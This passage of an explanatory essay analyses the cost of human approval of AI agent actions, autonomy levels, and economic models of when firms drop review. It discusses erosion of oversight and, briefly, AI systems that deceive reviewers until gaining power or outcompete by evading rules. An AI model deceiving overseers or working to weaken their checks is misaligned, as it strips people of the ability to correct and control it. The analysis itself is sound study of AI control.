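# Cost of Human Review and Reliability Thresholds as Drivers of Delegation to AI

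## Human review of AI actions and what it costs

Human review means a person checks what an AI system has done or proposes to do. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An agent can do harm directly, for example by deleting a file, while a chatbot's bad advice does no harm until somebody follows it. Developers of agents therefore include approval steps, where the AI must wait for a person's approval before it continues.

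Each approval step requires a person to read the request, and the work stops until they answer. People can avoid this effort and delay by removing the step, which delegates to the AI by letting it act or decide on their behalf. How well human review can keep people in control of capable AI depends partly on how much effort and delay it adds and on how people respond.

### Capability, power and delegation

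In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the word "intelligence" conflates capability, or what an AI can do, with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". A model may be capable of writing a perfect bank transfer order, but it has no power over anyone's money until somebody gives it access to an account and lets the order go through.

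In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people fear losing control of AI because growing capability gives AI systems more power, and enough power leaves people unable to control them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing without limit, so preventing a loss of control requires blocking one of these two steps. Many people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power away from a sufficiently capable system, so they work on alignment, which tries to ensure that even a very powerful AI does not act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think power can be kept from such systems, and they focus on preventing growing capability from giving AI more power. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself.

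Delegation is one way a capable AI system can gain power. A system could also exploit a stolen password or a careless configuration, but delegation requires only a person who finds it convenient to hand something over. An approval step limits this power by requiring a person to agree to each action. For example, an agent can propose a bank transfer, but no money moves until somebody approves it. If the account holder removes that step, the agent can move money on its own, even though its abilities haven't changed.

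Requiring human approval limits an AI's power only if the reviewer's "yes" reflects their own judgment. An AI that could talk reviewers into anything would have power despite the approval step. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they admit that their case for control is stronger if that prediction holds.

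### Forms of review and levels of autonomy

Human review costs the most when a person must approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an extreme kind of oversight, and they expect it to end in rubber-stamping or to lose out to less safe competitors. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, comes close to it in Manual mode, where it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar setting. Under the strictest of the common policies in OpenAI's documentation, it asks before it runs any command outside a trusted set.

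A reviewer can approve an agent's plan instead of approving each action separately. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the code until the user accepts. The user can then let the agent carry out the whole plan or still approve each edit. A plan is easier to judge than isolated commands because it shows what the commands are for, but it gives less detail. A plan that includes "clean up the old files" may look harmless without showing the reviewer which files the agent means.

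A person can also watch the agent, which keeps working without approval unless the person interrupts it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a version of this with simulated military drones. The software announced that it was about to arm or fire a weapon, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto the action. Some software developers now automate part of this monitoring. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) built a relay that passes messages between two coding agents. The relay freezes and sends an alert if anything odd happens.

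Checking results afterwards lets an AI agent work without interruption. Claude Code's "accept edits" mode, for example, lets the agent change files in the user's working folder without asking, and the user reviews the changes later. This suits work that the user can reverse. It offers little protection against irreversible actions, meaning those that can't be undone without unacceptable effort or expense, because the message has already been sent or the data deleted by the time the user checks.

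The last step is auto-approval, in which the agent acts without waiting for a person's approval. A second AI model can still review the agent's actions in the user's place, as in Claude Code's auto mode, which is the default for interactive sessions in recent versions.

This order, from approving everything to checking afterwards, reliably ranks the kinds of review by delay, but less reliably by the attention they take. Closely watching an agent for three hours takes more time than most people would spend answering its questions. Watching takes little attention only when the watcher mostly does something else. Reading the results can also take a long time, because agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second for coding agents, against about 5 per second for an adult reader.

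Researchers have ranked such arrangements for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are based on the user's role. To show how the levels differ, Feng and colleagues imagined the same agent at each one, with the same model, tools and request, which was to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

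| Level and user's role | What the agent does with the request | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user does the research | The user approves each suggested action before the agent carries it out |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the tasks with the user | The user edits the plan and can take over the agent's work at any time |
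| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which literature to explore further | The user comments on the plan and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | Chooses sources and data alone, and stops when it needs a login or a sign-off | The user answers only when the agent is stuck or an action is on a list for approval |
| 5. Observer | Turns the original request into a finished report | The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch |

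A person approves every action at level 1, approves a plan at levels 2 and 3, and can only watch and check later at level 5. The name of level 4, "approver", can mislead because the person sees only the exceptions, which makes it the second most autonomous level, not the strictest. At level 4, someone, or the agent itself, must also know which actions are serious enough to need a person. Feng and colleagues regard that as an open problem.

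Their larger point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can work at level 5 on a simple task. Better models therefore don't raise the level of autonomy by themselves; people choose the level, and cost is one reason they might choose a higher one.

### Attention and delay

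Each request for approval takes the attention of a paid reviewer and holds up the work until the reviewer responds. These two effects are easy to confuse because the same request causes both.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 120 times during a job, and each request takes 15 seconds to read and answer. The person reviewing them spends 30 minutes in total. Suppose also that ten of the requests arrive while the person is at lunch or in a meeting, and each waits 20 minutes. If the agent can do nothing else in the meantime, those ten requests make the job finish 200 minutes later than it would have with the person at the desk, even though they take only two and a half minutes to answer.

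Reducing the reviewer's attention and reducing the delay call for different remedies. A clearer prompt that takes 5 seconds to read would cut the attention from 30 minutes to 10 but leave the 200-minute delay unchanged. An employee who only waits for requests would remove the delay, but the employer would pay for the whole shift. Approving a plan at the start, while the person is still at the desk, helps with both. The cost of delay varies far more than the cost of the reviewer's time. A job that runs overnight can lose 200 minutes without anyone noticing, whereas the same delay during a website outage could cost more than the reviewer's monthly salary.

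Figures from companies that sell agents suggest that 120 requests is not an extreme number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the load at dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day, nearly all of which end in approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may act freely. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user, taking three hours in total at 15 seconds each.

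Both companies seem to find the delay at least as troublesome. Trębacz and colleagues write that the restrictions often make long background sessions impossible, and that there are "large productivity costs" when agents must stop every few minutes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* likewise says that under the company's earlier default, a user could not start a large task and walk away. Neither company estimated the cost of the delay, and each had a reason to stress the burden of prompts because it was introducing a product that removes most of them.

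### One person and several agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft and found that idle time while waiting for one agent usually led them to start another. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at once. Running more agents reduces the person's idle time but increases the time agents spend waiting for the person. If the person leaves the desk for 20 minutes, three agents can lose a combined hour of work, compared with 20 minutes for a single agent.

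Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can handle, a number they call the fan-out. Let NT be the time for which a machine can run well without attention, and IT the time a person needs to deal with it when it does need attention. Then

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

An agent that runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help gives a fan-out of 5, since the person can serve four others while the first one runs. Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula assumes a person who always responds at once. They added the waiting time, WT, that passes before the person turns to the machine:

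fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each agent in the example waits 5 minutes for its turn, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.

To measure the waiting, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones with one of four levels of computer assistance. Operators took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 263.7 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Counting the waiting reduced the predicted number of drones per person by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on the kind of assistance. The reduction was smallest with the 30-second veto, under which the software did not have to wait for permission to arm or fire, but operators still overlooked drones that needed a new route.

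There were only three people at each level of assistance, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, and a drone that flies into danger is a different problem from a coding agent that sits idle. Still, the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed described the same kind of lapse. They sometimes found that an agent had stopped because nobody had answered its question, which one of them called "wasting my agent's time". The developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, which were also the signals that needed the quickest response.

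Better tools can shorten this kind of wait. Long and colleagues built a system that helps developers plan parallel work and shows on one screen which agents need attention. In a test on short coding tasks, 16 developers using the system completed 63 percent more tickets (small work items) in a given time and supervised about one more agent at peak. But they did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. The system made requests easier to notice but apparently didn't make the agents' work easier to judge, and a person who supervises more agents has more work to judge.

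### The objection

Narayanan and Kapoor describe letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end as "an ever-present temptation", though they expect its risks and market forces to limit it. Critics of relying on human review expect people to give in to it. They argue that as AI becomes more reliable, each check stops fewer errors but takes as much attention and causes as much delay as before, so people will drop one check after another. In their view, AI will end up with wide authority that nobody decided to give it as a whole, and human approval will no longer be a means of control.

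The evidence needs to show whether people drop checks only where errors are easy to correct or another safeguard takes over, or also where an error would be severe and irreversible.

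## Whether competition forces people to give AI more authority

People who find approval steps tedious can still decide to keep them. Competition makes that harder, because a firm that keeps its checks may lose business to firms that don't. Several writers have argued that this pressure will push people to hand over authority whether they want to or not. The argument has four steps:

1. Human review costs money and slows the work.
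2. A firm that drops a check can charge less or deliver sooner than its rivals.
3. The rivals drop the check too, or they lose customers and shrink.
4. AI becomes more reliable, another check stops too few errors to justify its cost, and the process repeats from step 2.

### Why rivals gain by dropping review

The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues against a proposal to build only "tool AIs", which compute answers and leave people to approve and carry out every action. The economic part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one step of a process is limited by that step's share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed.

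The gain from removing human review grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to do a job, a person takes 10 minutes to check it, and the next job starts only after the check. Dropping the check raises output by about 17 percent. If a later agent does the job in 5 minutes, dropping the same check triples output, even if the agent is no more reliable than before. A firm could instead keep the check and hire more reviewers so that agents don't have to wait, but it would need two reviewers for each of the faster agents, whereas one reviewer can keep up with six of the slower agents.

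Gwern also expects reviewers to stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is a favorable case for this argument because every game has a clear result and a bad move harms nobody outside it. Companies often require approval for a different reason, to stop the rare action that would do serious damage. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of extreme losses may slow or even stop adoption of autonomous agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there".

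In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) tells a story, which he calls speculative, about how a firm might stop checking an AI's work. People check the output carefully at first, but after months or years without a correction, the firm removes the oversight "in the name of efficiency". A company whose AI has produced good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year starts to ask it for whole campaigns. The company then gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because the campaigns run better that way.

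If reviewers have actually read an AI's advertisements for a year without correcting any, the firm has a reason to stop checking them. That record is a much weaker reason to give the AI control of the bank account, because the AI did not control the account during that year. Hendrycks's story is plausible partly because a busy firm may treat the two as the same decision.

Hendrycks compares this competition to natural selection, which needs only three conditions: the members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems will meet all three. An AI instructed "don't get caught" would then tend to outcompete one instructed "don't break the law", because it has more options. Even if a careful developer built a well-behaved AI, worse-behaved ones could displace it.

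Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI developers have already given up safety for performance. People could inspect the rules of older programs such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, but the field moved to neural networks, which perform better and are much harder to understand. This shows that competition can weaken a useful safeguard. It is less direct evidence about approval steps, because a firm can keep them for a few dangerous actions and still use the better technology. Hendrycks also allows that unprecedented coordination between companies and between countries could prevent the competitive struggle.

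*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole economies. It predicts that firms that keep strict human oversight will fall behind firms that cede control to AI, perhaps until they can no longer compete. Two other pressures also favor delegation. Governments tax and regulate human labor but have few equivalent rules for AI, which makes human reviewers relatively expensive. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so fewer people learn to judge the AI's work.

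Kulveit and colleagues worry about people losing influence over economies and states, as well as about the quality of individual decisions. In their view, economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to represent its citizens. This loss of influence could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a plot by AI systems to take power.

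Such scenarios depend on steady improvement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual disempowerment, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as their shared assumption. The fourth step of the competition argument depends on the same assumption. If reliability stopped improving while some checks still saved firms more than they cost, firms would have no commercial reason to drop those checks.

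### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the competition argument into an economic model. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The model compares two costs for each task. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have AI do the work, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is what the firm pays to have a person establish that the work is right. In the model,

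cost to verify = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time an error takes to show itself, and S is the expert's stock of experience.

The delay t before an error appears may be milliseconds for a programming error or years for a bad venture capital investment. With wage and experience fixed, a task whose errors take four times as long to appear costs four times as much to verify. Catalini and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a person who vouches for the work remains answerable for it until the outcome is known, not just while reading it. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee problems without waiting for them, but experts also charge more. If their wages rise faster than their experience, verification by the most experienced people becomes more expensive.

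A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the human wage. It verifies the result when the cost to verify is below its budget for verification. These two comparisons give four kinds of task:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | AI does the work and people verify it ("Safe Industrial Zone") | AI does the work and nobody properly verifies it ("Runaway Risk Zone") |
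| **Expensive to automate** | People do the work, and others can check it ("Human Artisan Zone") | People do the work, and others cannot affordably check it ("Pure Tacit Zone") |

Cheaper automation moves tasks from the bottom row to the top. Moving them to the left requires cheaper verification, but verification depends on human time and experience, so its cost falls more slowly. Verification could even become harder. Junior staff gain experience by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work trains fewer future experts. The remaining experts produce corrections that developers can use to train AI, which lowers the cost of automation further. The two main remedies Catalini and colleagues suggest are tools that reveal errors sooner, which reduce t, and simulated practice, which raises S.

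The formula probably exaggerates how hard some tasks are to verify. It rates any work with slow results as hard to verify, even when a short inspection would find most of the errors. A lawyer may spot a missing clause in a contract within ten minutes, although a dispute over that clause might not arise for years. The model is more convincing for work such as business strategy, where even an expert struggles to recognize a bad decision before seeing its results.

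### Losses that fall on others

A firm may have good reason to use AI without verifying its work, even when this makes society worse off. Catalini and colleagues call such deployment "privately rational". In their model, the firm chooses its verification budget B to minimize

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L.

C(B) is the amount the firm spends on verification, and L is the amount of work its AI does. s is the share of this work that people can verify, which grows with the budget. τ is the AI's alignment with human intentions, on a scale from 0 to 1. ℓ is the price the firm itself pays for each unit of bad work that escapes verification.

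Suppose a firm's AI does 1,000 units of work, people can verify 40 percent of it, and alignment is 0.9. Then 0.1 × 0.6 × 1,000, or 60 units, are bad and unverified. If the firm pays nothing for the harm they cause, ℓ is zero, and verification only adds to its costs. As ℓ rises, the firm gains more from reducing the 60 units and spends more on doing so.

In the model, better alignment reduces the firm's spending on verification, much as the fourth step of the competition argument predicts. But a firm that deploys more AI has more to lose from unverified errors, which gives it a reason to spend more. As AI spreads, the review budget may therefore rise or fall, depending on how quickly alignment improves, how much AI the firm uses and how much of the harm it pays for.

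A simpler example isolates that last factor. Suppose a review would cost a firm 10 and prevent all the errors in question. Without it, the firm can expect to lose 4 and other people 20.

- The firm saves 10 and loses 4 by dropping the review, so it gains 6.
- Society as a whole saves 10 and loses 24, so it is worse off by 14.
- If liability shifts more than 6 of the outside loss onto the firm, the firm's own expected loss exceeds 10 and it keeps the review.

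Competition adds to the pressure on a firm to drop human review. A rival that drops the review can charge up to 6 less and still break even, so a conscientious firm may lose customers if it keeps the review. If liability is high enough, competition favors keeping the review, because dropping it would raise a firm's costs.

If the AI makes half as many errors, the expected losses fall to 2 for the firm and 10 for others. The total of 12 still exceeds the cost of the review, but liability must now shift more than 80 percent of the outside loss to the firm, instead of 30 percent, for the firm to keep reviewing. If the AI makes a quarter as many errors as it did originally, the losses fall to 1 and 5, and dropping the review benefits society too. In this example, dropping the review is harmful at intermediate levels of reliability, where the firm saves money by not checking but total expected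 losses still exceed the cost of the review.

If customers bore the losses from AI failures and could see which firms reviewed their AI's work, they would pay more for reviewed work, which could solve the problem without any law. Catalini and colleagues expect that customers often won't be able to tell whether work was verified, so cheaper unverified work will drive out verified work. They also argue that firms would compete to verify and insure their AI's work if failures cost them enough. On their account, competition is dangerous when firms don't have to pay for the harm they cause.

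### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that having a person approve every AI action usually fails. But they argue that people can still control AI in other ways, such as audits, limited access and automatic stops.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to discourage recklessness, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. In the example above, they are claiming that the firm's own loss is usually well over 4. That seems right when errors quickly hurt paying customers. A shop whose agent sends out wrong orders has to pay for refunds and loses repeat business. The claim is less convincing when the damage appears late or falls on people who never dealt with the firm. They acknowledge exceptions, since the competitive benefits of AI may be unusually large and a very powerful company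 could do enormous damage before the market punished it.

They think an AI would have to work reliably in less critical settings before anyone let it make consequential decisions. If a robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal when sent to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Hendrycks describes almost the same process, in which AI gains authority through a good record, but he thinks this is how people lose control.

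Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hendrycks over whether good behavior in minor tasks predicts good behavior with more authority. Behavior in minor tasks is useful evidence about ordinary incompetence, since a system that misreads simple instructions will probably misread important ones. It would not expose a system that behaved well only until it had enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem that developers can address through testing and monitoring. Hendrycks expects competition to favor AI systems that deceive people, which would make the problem harder over time.

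Narayanan and Kapoor recommend regulation where markets fail. They point out that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, including in American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats and mines. Customers and workers could not easily judge the dangers, so companies could leave them to bear the harm. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this kind of competition ended once regulation made the companies pay for that harm. They see the same forces in aviation and driverless cars. A regulator could also require every firm to carry out a particular review, so that no rival could gain by dropping it.

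Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example of regulatory failure. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond to the possible harms. One reason is that researchers still dispute how these algorithms affect users, whereas people can usually trace a transport accident to a product and a company. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. An agent that deletes a customer's database is like a transport accident, while one that makes thousands of slightly unfair hiring recommendations is closer to social media.

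This distinction also matters for Catalini and colleagues' model. Errors that take years to appear are expensive to check for and hard to trace to the firm responsible, so liability is likely to be weakest for some of the work that firms have the most reason to leave unverified. Catalini and colleagues propose mandatory insurance and audit trails alongside strict liability. Insurance and audit trails could help because they do not rely entirely on a victim proving years later what went wrong.

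Regulation also has to arrive in time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so competition could weaken the regulation that should restrain it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow regulation is a problem, and note that people did not hold car manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car. A delay of decades is much worse if the harm is irreversible. In 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it, and they called the speed of adoption a key measure to watch. Self-improving AI, the kind of discontinuity Narayanan made an exception for in his 2026 lecture, would leave regulators little time to respond.

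Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their reply leaves some of the competition argument unanswered. Gwern's examples include American military drones, where Gwern thought a shortage of pilots and operational pressure were turning human overseers into rubber stamps. Hendrycks also expects military rivalry to drive delegation.

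For civilian AI, Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear reason for countries to race by neglecting safety, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They compare this with nuclear power, which did not produce an arms race as nuclear weapons did. Catalini and colleagues are more pessimistic because they assume that governments care about their strength relative to a rival's. Under that assumption, if safety work slows progress, each government gains by cutting it whatever the other does, even though both would be safer if neither did. Courts and regulators can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but rival states would have to agree on limits themselves and find a way to verify each other's compliance.

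## When it pays to drop a human check on one action

The competition argument assumes that AI will at some point become reliable enough for a firm to save money by dropping a check. That point depends on the cost of the check, the share of errors the reviewer notices and the harm an error does.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI agent gets a certain kind of action wrong with probability p, and each error that goes through costs L. A review costs c, including the reviewer's time and the delay. The reviewer catches a share k of the errors (the catch rate).

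Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, the missed errors still cost p × (1 − k) × L, and the review itself costs c. Review is therefore cheaper when

c < p × k × L.

Review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below c / (k × L). Reliability is the probability that the AI gets the action right, so the reliability threshold for dropping review is 1 − c / (k × L).

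If a review costs $4, an error costs $500 and the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, the break-even error rate is 4 / (0.8 × 500), or 1 percent. If the agent is wrong 3 percent of the time, each $4 review prevents an average of $12 in losses. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, it prevents only $2, and the firm saves money by dropping it.

| Cost of review | Loss from an error | Catch rate | Break-even error rate | Reliability threshold |
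|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $500 | 0.8 | 1% | 99% |
| $4 | $500 | 0.136 | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| $4 | $1 million | 0.8 | 5 in a million | 99.9995% |
| $1 | $500 | 0.8 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

The catch rate of 0.136 comes from an experiment in which people approved agents' actions. With a reviewer that poor, it is rational to drop the check much sooner. If the agent is wrong 3 percent of the time, the review costs $4 and prevents only about $2 of expected loss. The firm could instead improve the review. A reviewer who caught 80 percent of the errors would be worth up to $12 per action.

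When an error costs $1 million, human review is still worth paying for even after large gains in reliability. An agent that errs once in 10,000 actions is a hundred times more reliable than one that errs once in 100, yet a $4 review of one of its actions still prevents $80 of expected loss.

Cheaper review also raises the reliability threshold. If better tools cut the cost of a review as fast as the AI's error rate falls, each dollar spent on review returns as much as before. *The Checking Problem* (2026), an analysis of AI in regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking limits deployment more than the frequency of errors does. Checking a field that an AI copied from a form takes far less time than finding and copying it by hand, so the AI saves money even if a person checks every field. In work that depends on judgment, checking can cost nearly as much as making the decision, so an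 AI saves little if a person must check every output.

### The cost of catching one error

A reviewer catches an error in a share p × k of reviews, so the average cost per error caught is c / (p × k). With a $4 review and a catch rate of 0.8, it grows tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold:

| AI's error rate | Reviews per error caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 | $50 |
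| 1% | 125 | $500 |
| 0.1% | 1,250 | $5,000 |
| 0.01% | 12,500 | $50,000 |

Review breaks even when the cost per error caught equals the loss from an error. If an error costs $500, review breaks even at an error rate of 1 percent. If an error costs $1 million, paying $50,000 to catch one is still worthwhile, but it may not look that way to a manager who sees 12,500 paid reviews for each one that catches an error. The manager sees the cost of review every month and may never have seen the loss.

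### Reviewers who make mistakes of their own

The simple rule assumes that a reviewer never makes things worse. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a version of the rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If r is the probability that a field is still wrong after review, review pays when the AI's error rate exceeds r + c / L. In the $500 example, if the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time and the reviewer misses a fifth of its errors, r is 0.2 percent. Since c / L is 0.8 percent, the threshold is again 1 percent.

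The two versions give different answers if reviewers also damage correct work. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors but changes one correct field in 1,000 to a wrong value. If the AI gets fewer than about one field in 800 wrong, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove, so review does harm even when it is free. This matters most where people can edit the AI's output. At an approval step, they can only accept or refuse, so their mistakes are missed errors and wrongful refusals.

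Wrongful refusals also have a cost. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals in the cost of sending a case to a person. If the reviewer in the $500 example wrongly refuses 2 percent of correct actions, at $50 each, the break-even error rate rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) makes a wider comparison for payment fraud. It counts fraud that automation approves but people would have caught, and legitimate payments that automation blocks, as costs of automation. It counts fraud that automation blocks but people would have missed as a benefit.

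Reviewers also get tired, so their catch rate depends on how much they have to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this for AI agents and finds that sending more actions to a person can make the outcome less safe, because each request pushes the reviewer toward approving without thought. Reviewing a harmless action can therefore lead the reviewer to miss errors later in the day, and a calculation for one action leaves those errors out.

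### How thoroughly to check

A reviewer can also check less without stopping entirely. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how many minutes to spend looking for an error, with diminishing returns. In its worked example, the reviewer takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and 10 minutes to repair it. A missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking takes more time than it saves when the AI's error rate falls below 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

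Above that rate, the best checking time shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes and catches roughly 92 percent of the errors. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer should spend about 50 seconds and catches 15 percent. A low catch rate can therefore result from sensibly spending less time checking a reliable AI, as well as from carelessness.

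In both cases 0.85 percent of the finished work contains an error. The better AI saves the reviewer time but does not change the quality of the work. Quality improves only when the AI's own error rate drops below 0.85 percent, at which point the reviewer has stopped checking. The exact result assumes that errors turn up at a steady rate as the reviewer searches, and Lijo found that the result does not hold under other search patterns.

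Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. A Claude model checked nine figures in a short financial brief that another model had supposedly drafted. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours lost. Looking up all nine figures would take 27 minutes, so a full check broke even at an error rate of 4.5 percent. When the stated rate was 2 percent, three in four reviewers checked nothing. At 10 percent and above, all of them checked everything. In 96 percent of reviews, the reviewer checked either all nine figures or none, although a single lookup would have caught about a third of the errors. The reviewers were given these times and did the arithmetic, so the experiment shows how such a system follows the rule but provides little evidence of how people behave.

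### Finding out the error rate and the loss

A firm that wants to apply the rule must first know how often its AI is wrong, and a mistaken estimate can lose more time than it saves. In another of Lijo's tests, 30 percent of the drafts contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3 percent. Of 40 reviewers, 29 checked nothing, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5 percent of briefs. Reviewers who knew the true rate let none through. Using the stated time values, the misinformed reviewers saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors they missed.

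Trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times better than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, even after counting the time saved on checking, while a reviewer who thinks it is ten times worse loses about 7 minutes.

A record without errors can support a low estimate of the error rate, but only if it is long. The number of consecutive correct actions a firm needs to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below some threshold is roughly 3 divided by that threshold. That is about 300 actions for the 1 percent threshold and about 600,000 for the threshold of 5 in a million. Checking 600,000 actions at $4 each would cost $2.4 million. These numbers assume that errors are independent. Lonkar warns that errors on invoices based on one supplier's template are not, since software that misreads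 one invoice will probably misread the others, so the firm needs a larger sample.

The people who check the record must also notice the errors in it. Suppose an agent is wrong 5 percent of the time and its reviewer catches 13.6 percent of the errors. The reviewer has about an even chance of approving 100 actions in a row, even though around five of them would be wrong. The firm in Hendrycks's story, which removes oversight after months without a correction, could be mistaking missed errors for reliability.

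The error rate can also change after the firm has measured it. Factory managers faced this problem long before AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a rule under which a factory should inspect either every part or none, depending on the share of defective parts and the costs. The rule assumes that the production process was stable when each batch was made. In 1985, Papadakis compared the rule with several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed it. Deming wanted to improve production until inspection could stop, but in several of the cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

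An AI agent's work can become unstable when its developer changes the model or when customers start sending different requests. A firm may notice the change if it still reviews the agent's actions. If it stops, it misses the errors that review would have caught and also loses a way to notice such changes. The break-even rule omits the second loss.

An average error rate can hide large differences between actions. If an agent is wrong 0.1 percent of the time on nine-tenths of its actions and 9.1 percent of the time on the rest, its average is 1 percent, and review in the $500 example just breaks even. But reviewing one of the harder actions prevents $36 of loss on average for $4, while reviewing an easy one prevents 40 cents. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* therefore applies the comparison to each case separately. This works only if the AI accurately estimates its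 own probability of error.

The loss is often harder to estimate than the error rate. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost $100 each and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,100, so with a $4 review and a catch rate of 0.8, the firm should keep reviewing until the error rate falls to 0.45 percent. A firm that has seen only the $100 errors will estimate the average loss at $100 and stop reviewing at an error rate of 5 percent. The rule also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1,000, but a small company that would go bankrupt from the larger loss has good reason to treat them differently.

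### When the person who delegates does not bear the loss

The rule identifies the cheapest option for whoever bears the losses from errors. A firm may leave those losses to outsiders, and an employee may leave them to an employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. The worker chooses what is best for them, and their employing institution cannot directly control the choice.

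Workers differ in execution efficiency, which determines how much effort the task takes by hand, and in checking ability, which determines how many AI errors they find for a given amount of effort. In the main example, both range from 0 to 1. The worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The institution also bears 30 percent of the worker's effort cost, and using the AI is free.

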